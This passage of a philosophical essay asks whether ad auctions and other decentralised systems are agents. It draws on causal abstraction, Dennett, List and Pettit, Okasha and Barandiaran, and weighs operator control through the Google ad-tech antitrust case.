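The definition also lets everything count as an agent, including the rock in the pipe, because every policy is a best response under a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this because such a description makes no false predictions, though it makes no useful ones either. They call an agent non-trivial if it behaves differently in at least two contexts, which excludes the rock. But something that changes its behaviour for no purpose would still qualify if it were assigned a constant utility function, so non-triviality is more useful for ruling out agents than for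 finding them.

The simpler model has to be a causal abstraction of the detailed one. Each of its variables stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, and it may leave some out. There are two translations, τ for outcomes and ω for changes that an experimenter might make. One can make a change *y* in the detailed model, let everyone respond, and translate the outcome. Or one can translate the change first and make it in the simple model. The abstraction is valid if both routes always give the same result:

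probability of τ(*V*) after change *y* = probability of *V\** after change ω(*y*)

Here *V* is the outcome in the detailed model and *V\** is the outcome in the simple one. If the decision-makers could settle into several equilibria, the simple model must reproduce all of them. A group is a collective agent if a valid simple model represents its joint behaviour as the decision of one agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues use these definitions to prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts' mechanisms respond to anything, because the mechanism of the whole then doesn't respond to anything either. For example, ten traffic lights that each run on a fixed timer can't together be a non-trivial agent. Their timing may happen to suit the traffic, but none of the lights would change its timing if the traffic changed.

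The proof also requires that every change in the simple model correspond to some change in the detailed one, and that the simple model not merge different situations that the supposed agent can observe. If it did merge them, a fixed rule could seem to change merely because the mix of situations under one label had changed. The result doesn't exclude ad auctions if one treats the bid multipliers as mechanisms, because multipliers respond to prices. It also doesn't imply that groups with responsive parts are agents.

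### A goal that neither part has

The actor-critic system, a common design for software that learns from rewards, is the clearest example of a whole with a goal that none of its parts has. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to pick an action. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic's utility is higher the closer its estimate is to the actual reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action the actor picks, so neither part has the reward itself as its utility.

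Suppose a robot can turn left or right. Turning left takes it to a green room with probability 0.3, and turning right takes it there with probability 0.8. Otherwise it ends up in a red room. It gets a reward 90% of the time in the green room and 10% of the time in the red one. An accurate critic estimates 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for turning left and 0.74 for turning right, so the actor turns right. If someone swaps the two rooms' reward rates, the estimates become 0.66 for left and 0.26 for right, and the actor turns left. If the critic's estimates had stayed fixed, the actor would have kept turning right.

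Kenton and colleagues found two agents in this system, but suggested that a coarser description with a single agent would also be accurate, which Jørgensen and colleagues prove. Substituting the critic's formula into the actor's rule turns the rule into "pick the action with the highest expected reward". The simple model can then leave out the critic and still predict the same action after any change to the rooms or the rewards. In that model, the decision-maker is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

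This shows that the goal of a whole need not be the goal of any part, but not that a whole can be an agent without a central controller, because the actor chooses all of the pair's actions. The proof also assumes that the critic has already learnt to estimate accurately. The framework describes systems that have settled into an equilibrium, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that it doesn't capture learners whose strategies cycle.

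Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group one agent either. Suppose two colleagues separately choose between an old file format and a new one. Each gets a benefit of 2 if they both choose the new format, 1 if they both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. Once both are using the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may well stay there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. The model with two separate choosers therefore has two possible outcomes, while the model with a single agent has only one, so the pair is not a collective agent under best response. If each colleague instead assumed that the other would adapt, both would choose the new format, and the pair would count as one agent. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason about one another, even when their goals stay the same.

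### Five countries voting on pollution

To see whether voting can turn many people into one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point, and suffers from the world total:

citizen's utility = *a* × *q* − *b* × *q*² − *d* × *Q*²

where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, using *A*, *B* and *D* for the country's own numbers. When all five countries are choosing their best response, each one pollutes by

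*q* = *A* ÷ 2*B* − (*D* ÷ *B*) × *Q*

The researchers then lowered the citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting votes. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into a new value of *A* ÷ *B* for each country, and tested the resulting predictions on 500 more.

They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, a generalisation of the second-price auction, payments between citizens make it worthwhile for them to report their preferences honestly. The country then picks the level of pollution with the highest total utility for its citizens. Under median voting, it adopts the median of the levels that citizens prefer. Under the random dictator rule, a citizen picked at random chooses the level.

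| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average differences between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution from before preferences changed, averaged over possible dictators in the random case.

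The citizens are the same under all three rules, so the rule for combining their preferences largely decides whether it helps to treat a country as one agent. Random dictator is the only rule of the three that puts one person in charge. At any given moment, the country pursues that person's goal, but the person keeps changing, so no single utility function predicts what the country will do over many votes. A central controller is therefore not enough to make a group behave consistently as one agent.

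The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, though. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and that sum has the same form as each citizen's utility. The simple model is therefore exactly right by construction, as Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge, and the remaining error comes from fitting it. The median result is more informative, but it also benefits from the assumed form of utility, because a country that adopts its median citizen's preferred level behaves exactly like that citizen, whose utility has that form. The simple model can go wrong mainly when a change in preferences makes someone else the median citizen.

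A more serious problem is that the baseline ignores the change in preferences, so any model that uses this information should beat it. The simple model can also produce any five levels of pollution exactly, given the right values of *A* ÷ *B*, and the neural network can use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to find those values. A comparison with a similar network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, would be more convincing, but the published results include only the baseline.

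The random dictator result could mislead in the opposite direction. The simple model makes one prediction for each country, and no single prediction can match the outcome of a random draw, so some of its error is due to chance. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. The simulation supports the claim that rules matter, but the 95.0% and 88.6% figures don't measure how far real countries or auctions are agents.

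### Whether a useful description is a fact about the system

A common objection to this approach is that usefulness to an observer is not a fact about the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) express this worry in their title, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict an ad auction bid by bid without needing to attribute a goal to it, while someone calculating by hand might find the idea of a goal very helpful. The auction is the same in both cases, so it seems odd for it to be an agent for one observer and not for the other.

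Dennett replies that some patterns are real even though only an observer with the right interests would notice them. He gives the example of a picture of 900 black and white dots that form vertical bars, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. If enough dots are changed at random, no shorter description exists and the picture no longer contains a pattern.

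Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no need to decide which of them has the true pattern. Observers can differ on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, but whether their bets pay off doesn't depend on them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* draws the same distinction in summarising his position as the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer.

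This puts Dennett between two other philosophers. As he describes them, Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain, while Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett argues that very many small details can combine to produce an orderly pattern, "as if by a hidden hand", without any orderly process behind it. If he is right, a decentralised algorithm could have a goal that none of its parts stores.

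Engel argues in *Le patternalisme de Dennett* (1995) that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how the level of goals relates to more physical levels. Causal abstraction answers the second objection fairly well, because its two translations specify that relationship precisely, at least for systems we can model. The first objection is harder to answer, since MacDermott and colleagues found that a poor choice of variables can make almost anything look goal-directed.

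Dennett's reply does seem to defeat the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation, provided that the predictions have to beat a strong alternative. In the voting simulation, the model that treated countries as agents was in effect compared with a prediction that never changed. To show that an ad auction is an agent in Dennett's sense, one would have to name its supposed goal in advance, change something such as the advertisers' budgets, and predict who wins the impressions. Those predictions would then have to be more accurate than those of an equally simple model that doesn't give the auction a goal, or nearly as accurate as those of a bid-by-bid model with much less work.

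## The view that goal-like behaviour is not enough for agency

Portia spiders scan the ground before setting off towards their prey, and they will take a long way round an obstacle even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes experiments that found no planning behind these detours. The spider picks its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, though someone who assumed it had planned a route would predict its path rather well.

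Stricter accounts of agency than Dennett's hold that a successful prediction of this kind isn't enough, because agency depends on how a system produces its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes a standard theory on which an agent acts intentionally and its own mental states cause what it does. That seems to rule out an ad auction. Other accounts don't require a mind in the ordinary sense and set conditions that a group of people or machines could in principle meet.

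### Beliefs, desires and action

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions of this type in a 2011 book. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises them, an agent must have states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process both and act on them. These conditions don't require a brain, so a company can have a belief in this sense if, say, its forecast of next year's sales guides what it buys. List and Pettit count companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities as agents.

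List treats the claim that something is an agent as a claim about what exists. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), List argues that social scientists represent firms and courts as pursuing goals and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. This is close to Dennett's reasoning, but List and Pettit also name the states an agent must have, so researchers can check whether an ad auction has them.

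Prices are an ad auction's best candidate for a belief. When more advertisers want to reach people in one city, bids and prices for impressions there rise, even though nobody has counted the advertisers. Autobidders then respond to the new prices. In this respect the auction plausibly has states that encode how things are.

A bid, however, combines the estimated chance of a result with how much the advertiser values that result. The shoe shop's impression was worth two cents because it had a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a $40 sale. An impression would also be worth two cents to a bank that earns $200 from a new account and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one. Beliefs and desires need to be separable, because new information should be able to change one without the other. A man who learns that a shoe shop has closed still wants shoes, so he goes to a different shop. The bidders' software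 keeps the two apart, but the exchange receives only the final number. If a bid drops to one cent, the exchange has no record of whether a sale became less likely or less valuable.

Desires are harder to find in an ad auction. Each budget and return target belongs to a single advertiser, and the exchange stores no preference about the overall pattern of ads. The rule that the highest bid wins is not a desire to sell to the highest bidder, because a desire can go unsatisfied and prompt another attempt, whereas the exchange applies its rule once and moves on. The auction can act, since it puts one ad on the phone instead of another. But it has no motivating state of its own, and so fails this condition, unless the advertisers' separate aims add up to a single objective, which is a mathematical question.

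### Three judges and one verdict

A group may have no coherent beliefs even if all its members have clear ones. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. By law, he owes them only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
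| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that he isn't liable.

Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit (2003) generalises it in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* as the discursive dilemma. The members of a housing association might vote in spring to keep fees as they are, in summer to repair the roof, and in autumn not to borrow. If the association has no savings, no treasurer could carry out all three decisions, even though a majority honestly voted for each. Pettit argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that professes purposes, and that the group must then impose reason on its judgements as a group. It is not enough for each member to be reasonable, since the three judges were each reasonable and the paradox still arose.

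The court has two obvious ways to decide the case. The judges can vote separately on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to the results, which makes the builder liable although two of the three judges think he isn't. Or they can vote only on the verdict and find him not liable, though no single reason for that verdict has a majority. Because the first method can commit the court to a verdict that most of its members reject, it is tempting to say that the group has a mind of its own.

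Voting on the reasons also gives members a motive to misreport their views. Judge B, who thinks the builder should not be held liable, can get that result by voting that there was no valid contract. The court then adopts, by two votes to one, a belief that only one of its judges holds.

An ad auction never produces the judges' contradiction, because the exchange ranks bids by a single number. If the shoe shop outbids the bank and the bank outbids a travel agent, the shoe shop also outbids the travel agent. But this ranking doesn't combine the bidders' views into a joint one. One bidder's model may classify the man reading the news article as a pensioner and another's as a teenager, so that he sees an ad for hearing aids above the article and one for exam tutoring below it. A court would have to choose between two such findings, but no part of the auction compares them, and no result depends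 on reconciling them. Because the auction has no professed purposes, Pettit's dilemma doesn't arise for it, but the auction also lacks the procedure that, on his account, makes a group an agent.

Pettit (2023) later distinguished five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. Advertisers acquiesce in a limited sense by accepting the exchange's rules. But nobody can speak or promise on behalf of the auction. If an exchange charges an advertiser for ads that never appeared, the advertiser complains to the operator, whose staff can apologise and promise a refund.

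### One purpose for many parts

Okasha requires an agent to have unity of purpose. For a person, this means that her goals fit together, or at least do not plainly conflict, and that her actions tend to further them. Small lapses are common, but if a person is disunified enough, other people can no longer say what she is trying to do.

Okasha applies the same idea to evolved organisms, which biologists often treat as if they were agents. A meerkat's warning behaviour has a function, but the goal of warning its companions belongs to the meerkat. The functions of an organism's parts support attributing a goal to the whole only if the parts all contribute to one overall goal, which for an organism is surviving and reproducing. Every evening, an ant infected with a certain parasite climbs a blade of grass, where a sheep is likely to eat it. No single goal of the ant's explains both this climbing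 and its foraging.

For an ad auction, the question is whether the autobidders' separate jobs contribute to one goal. They compete, since every impression the shoe shop wins is one that the bank loses. But parts that work against each other can still serve one goal. The muscles that bend an arm pull against the ones that straighten it, and both serve the same body. On Okasha's account, unity depends on why the parts are there. Both sets of muscles evolved because they helped the organism. An autobidder is in the auction because an advertiser expects to gain from it, and the advertiser will withdraw it if the gains stop, however much its bids helped to match impressions with buyers.

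Parts of the auction can also work against the most plausible common purpose. If that purpose is to give each impression to the advertiser who values it most, an autobidder works against it when it spends its slack on an impression that a rival values more, as could happen in the three-impression example.

In a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson reports that Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms, colonies so integrated that they work like one organism. Okasha's reason is that members' selfish interests can undermine a group's unity. An ad auction's members have little besides selfish interests, so it is far from being a superorganism.

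### A boundary, a source of action and a norm

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) also require an agent to be a distinct whole. It must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line (individuality). It must be an active source of its interactions with its environment (interactional asymmetry). It must also regulate this activity by its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet (normativity).

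On this view, the model case of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards food. It produces and maintains its own membrane, drives its own movement, and must move the right way to stay alive. Other cases lack one of these features. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors follow no norm of hers. A kitten needs warmth, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one regulating its temperature. A gliding bird, which Rosenblueth and colleagues classed as passive, can count as active on this account, because small movements of its wings control how the wind carries it.

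An individual here is a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. A single auction lasts less than a second and sustains nothing. The ad market as a whole comes closer to meeting this definition, because exchanges need bidders, bidding firms need exchanges to buy from, and many websites need the money. The exchange depends on the electricity company, but the company would carry on without the exchange, so it is outside the network. The shoe shop supplies money and may depend on ads for its sales, so it seems to belong to the network, in which case its suppliers may too. It is therefore unclear whether the auction has a boundary of its own, and any boundary it has probably includes much more than the software.

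The auction plausibly meets the condition of being a source of action. A person triggers it by opening a page, but Barandiaran and colleagues require only that a system repeatedly alters the terms on which it interacts with its environment. The auction changes what people see based on budgets and multipliers that depend on its own history.

In a footnote, they also argue that an agent's regulation of itself can't come from one subsystem in charge, "a kind of central controller". A part that applies a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest, acts on the system like an outside constraint. On this view, the lack of a central controller, usually seen as a problem for agency, counts in an ad auction's favour. However, the exchange's pricing rule counts against it because the rule is such a norm.

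The auction most clearly fails the normativity condition. If faulty models send impressions to the wrong buyers for a week, advertisers lose money and the operator may lose customers, but the exchange goes on comparing bids as before, with nothing at stake for the auction itself. An exchange that did this for long enough would lose its bidders and close, so its survival arguably does depend on allocating impressions well. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require the system itself to compensate for such threats. Like the kitten, an exchange in trouble relies on outside help, because its operator's staff must change the rules. Counting the operator as part of the system would solve this problem, but the system would then include managers who can choose on its behalf.

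Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. If he is right, the fact that an auction's bids settle into an equilibrium does not show that the auction has that equilibrium as a goal.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a cruder test of whether something is a candidate for having goals. They ask whether it could keep itself going if it were moved elsewhere in its normal environment. A beehive could, but most organs couldn't unless someone carefully reconnected them to the rest of a body. Bourrat and Barron restrict the test to living systems, and it gives no clear answer for an ad exchange, whose servers would do nothing in a new place until bidders and websites connected to them. The exchange comes close to passing if bidders and websites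 are resources, like flowers for bees, but it fails if they are more like the rest of the body that an organ needs.

### Whether firms and colonies would pass

Conditions this strict may exclude too much. Firms contain plenty of conflict, such as when sales staff want to offer discounts that the finance department wants to refuse, or when colleagues compete for the same promotion. Insect colonies contain conflict too, and *How many ways can you die?*, a paper on definitions of death, points out that unity of purpose breaks down quite often even within single organisms, so absolute unity can't be the standard. Okasha agrees that near-unity is enough. Wilson adds that people are often disunified as well, and that if unity comes in degrees, it is less clear how it can settle which things are agents.

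This weakens unity of purpose as a yes-or-no test, but the firm is still more unified than the auction. When two departments disagree about discounts, managers can set a policy that both follow. Fourie describes the philosopher Peter French's account, in which a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules form an internal decision structure that combines individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision. An auction's rules also turn many bids into one result, but the losing bidders don't adopt that result as their own. They bid for the next impression with the same aims as before.

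Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie also reports, thinks that even French's structure is not enough for agency. He argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Anyone who accepts this will deny that firms are agents, so comparing ad auctions to firms won't persuade them that auctions are agents.

Another reply is that the strict conditions describe one kind of agent. The Stanford entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still have genuine agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says that philosophers who start from intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that an approach based on intentions can't establish the autonomous agency of systems that contain humans but are not themselves human. She thinks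 the approach behind Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions can, partly because those conditions don't require an agent to be alive. Groups may therefore qualify as agents more easily under an account modelled on bacteria than under one modelled on people.

*Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 paper on goals in biology, is more permissive still. It defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and includes social groups. The parts must be integrated well enough to achieve goals that differ in scale or kind from their own. Intelligence comes in degrees, and its lower forms require only persistence and more than one way of promoting a goal. An ad auction could count as an agent on this view, but only if someone can first identify its goal, which is in dispute.

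### Dropping the word "agent"

One could also stop asking whether such systems are agents. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that researchers have never agreed on what an agent is, that broad definitions include thermostats and perhaps even soap bubbles, and that properties such as autonomy and intention are very hard to measure. They think that in AI research, talk of beliefs and planning adds nothing to the mathematics and can hide how a system works. They would rather study properties of whole systems, such as how the parts interact and what kinds of order emerge.

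Researchers can study how an ad auction behaves without defining agency. They can measure how far prices rise when every advertiser's budget grows by a tenth, whether prices then settle, and how long that takes, instead of asking whether the auction wants high prices.

But Gardner and Baulin still reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably means only living things. This is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by an agent. A list of system properties would also leave out the useful fact that people can bargain with firms, threaten them and hold them to their promises. It is reasonable to ask whether people could do any of this with an ad auction, and that is hard to ask without some idea of agency.

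### Sorting agency into kinds

Other recent work keeps the word and tries to make it more specific. Fourie mentions a scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that profiles each AI system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. An ad auction would probably rate high on efficacy, because it determines which ads many people see, and fairly high on autonomy as long as the operator leaves the rules alone. It would rate low on generality because it only sells ads. Rating the complexity of its goals would require first establishing that it has goals.

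Fourie objects that such profiles measure how much agency a system has without identifying the type. Fourie's own typology classifies agency as legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Three are conventional, including the legal agency of a corporation. Three are contested, including the moral agency of non-human collectives. The other two, which are controversial, concern non-human individuals, such as animals or AI systems.

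If an ad auction is an agent, it is most naturally a non-human collective. It is still disputed whether such collectives can be moral agents, and an auction looks like a weaker candidate than a company. Its legal position is clearer. Fourie defines legal agency as the ability of a legal person to create, alter or end rights and duties by acting. Legislators could in principle make an auction a legal person, as they have done with corporations, without changing how it allocates ads. At present, it isn't one. Each sale creates a duty to pay, but the winner owes the money to a company.

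## The view that the real agents are the companies that run the auction

When an ad auction goes wrong, staff at the company that runs it have to fix it. So perhaps the auction seems to have no controller only because observers overlook the company. On this view, the company is the agent and the auction is its tool, just as an excavator is its driver's tool.

The comparison is hasty, because an auction's operator doesn't choose each ad the way a driver chooses each movement of an excavator. The operator does control a great deal, but "control" can mean several things.

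### Three kinds of control

Someone can control a system by writing its rules, by setting its target or by choosing each of its actions. These powers are often split between different people or groups. When a van delivers parcels, for example, the city council decides which streets are one-way, a dispatcher sets a target of forty parcels by five o'clock, and the driver chooses each turn.

Strictly, only the driver is a central controller. But rules and targets can be so restrictive that setting them amounts to control. If the council closes every street but one, it has in effect picked the route. The case for treating the company as the real agent therefore depends on how much its rules and targets leave for others to decide.

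### What an operator decides

Choosing an auction format, such as first-price, determines how bids turn into a winner and a price, but the winner still depends on who bids what.

Minimum prices can leave less of the outcome to the bids. Suppose two advertisers bid 10 and 3 in a second-price auction. With no minimum, the winner pays 3. A minimum of 5 raises the price to 5, and a minimum of 11 leaves the impression unsold. A single minimum that applies to everyone is a rule, but software that sets a new minimum for each bidder and each impression is closer to choosing what the auction does, since it can exclude any bidder by asking for more than that bidder will pay.

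Operators of search ads commonly rank ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, such as the predicted chance of a click. If a shoe shop bids $2 per click and has a predicted 3% chance of getting one, its ad scores 6 cents. A bank that bids $3 with a 1.5% chance scores 4.5 cents, so the shop wins despite bidding less. If the operator's model had put the bank's chance at 2.5%, the bank would have scored 7.5 cents and won.

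An operator that could choose every score after seeing the bids could make any bidder win. Scoring gives the operator less than full control only because the scores follow a formula that it fixed beforehand. The formula also includes a target, since ranking ads by expected clicks favours ads that people click on over, for example, ads that they are later glad to have seen.

Advertisers that use autobidders choose their own budgets or return targets, but often from options set by the operator. The operator's own software may then bid for advertisers competing in the same auction. A person who bid for two rival buyers while working for the auctioneer would have an obvious conflict of interest.

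Return targets make this conflict hard to detect. In the earlier example, the advertiser paid 13 for two of the three impressions, worth 18 together, though its target allowed it to spend 18. Software that favoured the seller could let the price rise to 17, and the advertiser's report would still show the target as met. The advertiser would notice the loss only if it knew that it could have paid less. This example is hypothetical, but regulators have broadly similar worries. Marketing Brew's *Google won't have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case* reports that the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2026, alleging that it "secretly inflated prices" in its search ad auctions. Amazon strongly disagrees with the allegation.

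An operator that does all this writes the rules, sets part of the target and owns the software that produces most of the numbers used in each sale. But even if it owned all the calculations, it would not be making one joint choice as long as each bid served its own advertiser's target.

### The case against Google

The best public evidence of what an operator can do with its rules comes from *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department's monopoly case over advertising technology. The case concerns Google's ad server, DFP, which websites use to decide which ad to show, and its ad exchange, AdX.

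In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had broken Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports her findings that Google had monopolised the worldwide markets for publisher ad servers and for ad exchanges in open-web display advertising, and had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. She rejected a further claim about the networks that advertisers use to buy ad space. The ruling is therefore good evidence about the selling side of the auction, but much weaker evidence about autobidders.

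Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, writes that the ruling found dozens of policies that Google had created to disadvantage competitors and manipulate auctions. Under one of them, First Look, AdX could buy an impression before other exchanges could bid. Publishers responded with header bidding, which brought in offers from several exchanges at once. Google countered with Last Look, in which DFP gave AdX the best of those offers as the price to beat, so a buyer on AdX could win by offering slightly more.

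Publishers could also defend themselves by setting a higher minimum price on AdX than on other exchanges. Google barred this in 2019 with its Unified Pricing Rules.

For example, suppose an advertiser who buys only through AdX values an impression at $2.50, and another advertiser offers $1.60 on a rival exchange. Since winners pay their own bids, the AdX buyer wants to bid just enough to win, perhaps $1.90 to be safe.

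1. Before the change, the site sets a minimum of $2.20 on AdX and $1.50 elsewhere. The AdX buyer raises its bid to $2.20, because the impression is still a bargain at that price. If the AdX buyer doesn't turn up, the site sells to the other advertiser for $1.60.
2. Google then requires the AdX minimum to be no higher than the others.
3. If the site sets $1.50 everywhere, the AdX buyer goes back to bidding $1.90, and the site loses 30 cents. If it sets $2.20 everywhere, it keeps the $2.20 sale but loses the $1.60 one whenever the AdX buyer is absent.

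The AdX buyer gains from the lower price. Google gains too, because AdX has less reason to cut its fee now that sites can no longer use minimum prices to push buyers towards a cheaper exchange. Montoya says Google's policies gave it full control of how publishers priced their ad space. This slightly overstates Google's control, since sites could still set a minimum price, though they had lost the most useful way of setting one.

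National Law Review reports that an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that ending the Unified Pricing Rules alone would reduce AdX's share of what buyers pay from 20% to about 16.6%, in line with rival exchanges. For every $1,000 that advertisers spend, sites would then receive about $834 instead of $800. This is a forecast, but the expert had little reason to exaggerate the benefit, because the plaintiffs were arguing that changes of this kind would not be enough.

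If the estimate is roughly right, a rule about minimum prices moved over 3 cents of every dollar from websites to Google, even though no one at Google chose the winner of any auction. This is the best argument that the companies are the real agents, because whoever writes the rules can largely decide who gains on average while leaving the individual sales to the bidders.

### What the court ordered

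Judge Brinkema decided on the remedies on 2 September 2026, in an opinion that the court unsealed two weeks later. The Department of Justice (2026) describes the result as substantial relief, including close integration between Google's products and those of its rivals. The department had asked for more than the judge granted. In its remedies brief, it called AdX and DFP's final auction logic, the code that picks the winning ad, the "chief weapons" of Google's unlawful campaign, and it wanted the judge to make Google sell AdX and publish that code.

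She refused both requests. According to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*, she wrote that "structural remedies are neither realistic nor needed" and that lack of trust alone could not justify a sale. Google must instead stop using First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules for indirect transactions, meaning sales through exchanges and similar channels. It must also let rival ad servers receive AdX bids on the same terms as DFP. A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will check its compliance for six years.

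The dispute was partly about which kind of control matters. The government argued that banning the old rules is not enough, because an owner with a motive to favour itself will find new ones that do so. The European Commission seems to agree. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's view that only selling part of Google's services would fix the same conduct. Judge Brinkema thought that restricting the rules and monitoring compliance would be enough.

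None of this is final. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google will appeal the liability ruling and that the Justice Department is considering its options. *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in early October the two sides still disagreed about how long Google should have to make the changes and who should monitor them. In mid-November, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* described them as still working through the final judgment. *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Google also planned to ask a New York court to delay a related private trial scheduled for April 2027. Publishers, including the Daily Mail, oppose the delay.

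Writing an auction's rules does not seem to be enough to make a company the agent behind it. Under the remedies, Google would run its auctions for six years partly under rules that Judge Brinkema imposed. If writing rules were enough, she would be one of the agents behind every ad that AdX sells, which seems wrong. A better reason for treating Google as the agent is that it writes rules, keeps adjusting them and profits from the results.

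### What an operator can't decide

Even a company that does all of this has to deal with bidders and publishers who react. Publishers adopted header bidding, for example, to get around an advantage Google had built into its own product. Regulators have the same problem. Digiday points out that opening up Google's technology doesn't guarantee that publishers and advertisers will move their business elsewhere.

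Autobidders react too, which can mislead an operator about the effect of its own rules. Suppose an advertiser always spends its full budget of $1,000 a day, divided evenly between two groups of impressions. As a test, the operator raises the minimum price for one group. Wins in that group now cost more, so the autobidder lowers its bid multiplier for both groups to stay within the budget. The advertiser might then spend $550 in the test group and $450 in the other. The test seems to show that the higher minimum raises revenue by 22%, but the operator still collects $1,000. If it raised the minimum everywhere, it would collect $1,000 again, unless the advertiser changed its budget.

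An operator therefore knows its rules far better than their consequences. It can change a minimum price in an afternoon, but it can only learn the effect by measuring how bidders respond, and it doesn't choose their budgets or targets.

Judge Brinkema's order may produce better evidence about how much of the outcome an operator leaves to the bidders. Google will have to provide a data file for each ad that DFP serves, with the candidate prices, any adjustments Google's software applied, and the reason the winning ad won. Researchers with access to these files could remove the adjustments and count how often the winner changes. If it changed in 1% of sales, the bids would mostly determine who wins, but if it changed in 40%, it would be hard to maintain that the operator only sets the rules. The count would be rough, since bidders who expected no adjustments might have bid differently.

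For now, the company view explains some things much better than others. Treating Google as an agent that wants revenue helps to explain why it stopped sites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX. It does little to predict whether the man reading the news article will see an ad for shoes or a bank account, because that depends on budgets, targets and predictions that change all day. The company is an agent and controls the auction in two of the three senses, but it doesn't follow that the auction is merely its tool or that the company intended every pattern in the ads.

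### Who answers for a harmful outcome

Suppose a lender sets an autobidder to get as many loan applications as it can for $20 each. The operator's model learns that people already in debt are the most likely to apply, so the autobidder bids the most to show them ads. Within a month, ads for expensive loans are reaching mainly people who can't afford them. The lender didn't ask for this audience, nobody at the operator picked it, and the websites only sold ad space.

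If the auction is an agent, the company that runs it can conveniently blame the auction when something goes wrong. Critics can fairly object that an auction has no money to pay compensation and no reputation to lose, so blaming it penalises nobody, and the company keeps its share of every sale. A company that profits from a system therefore has a motive to describe it as an agent.

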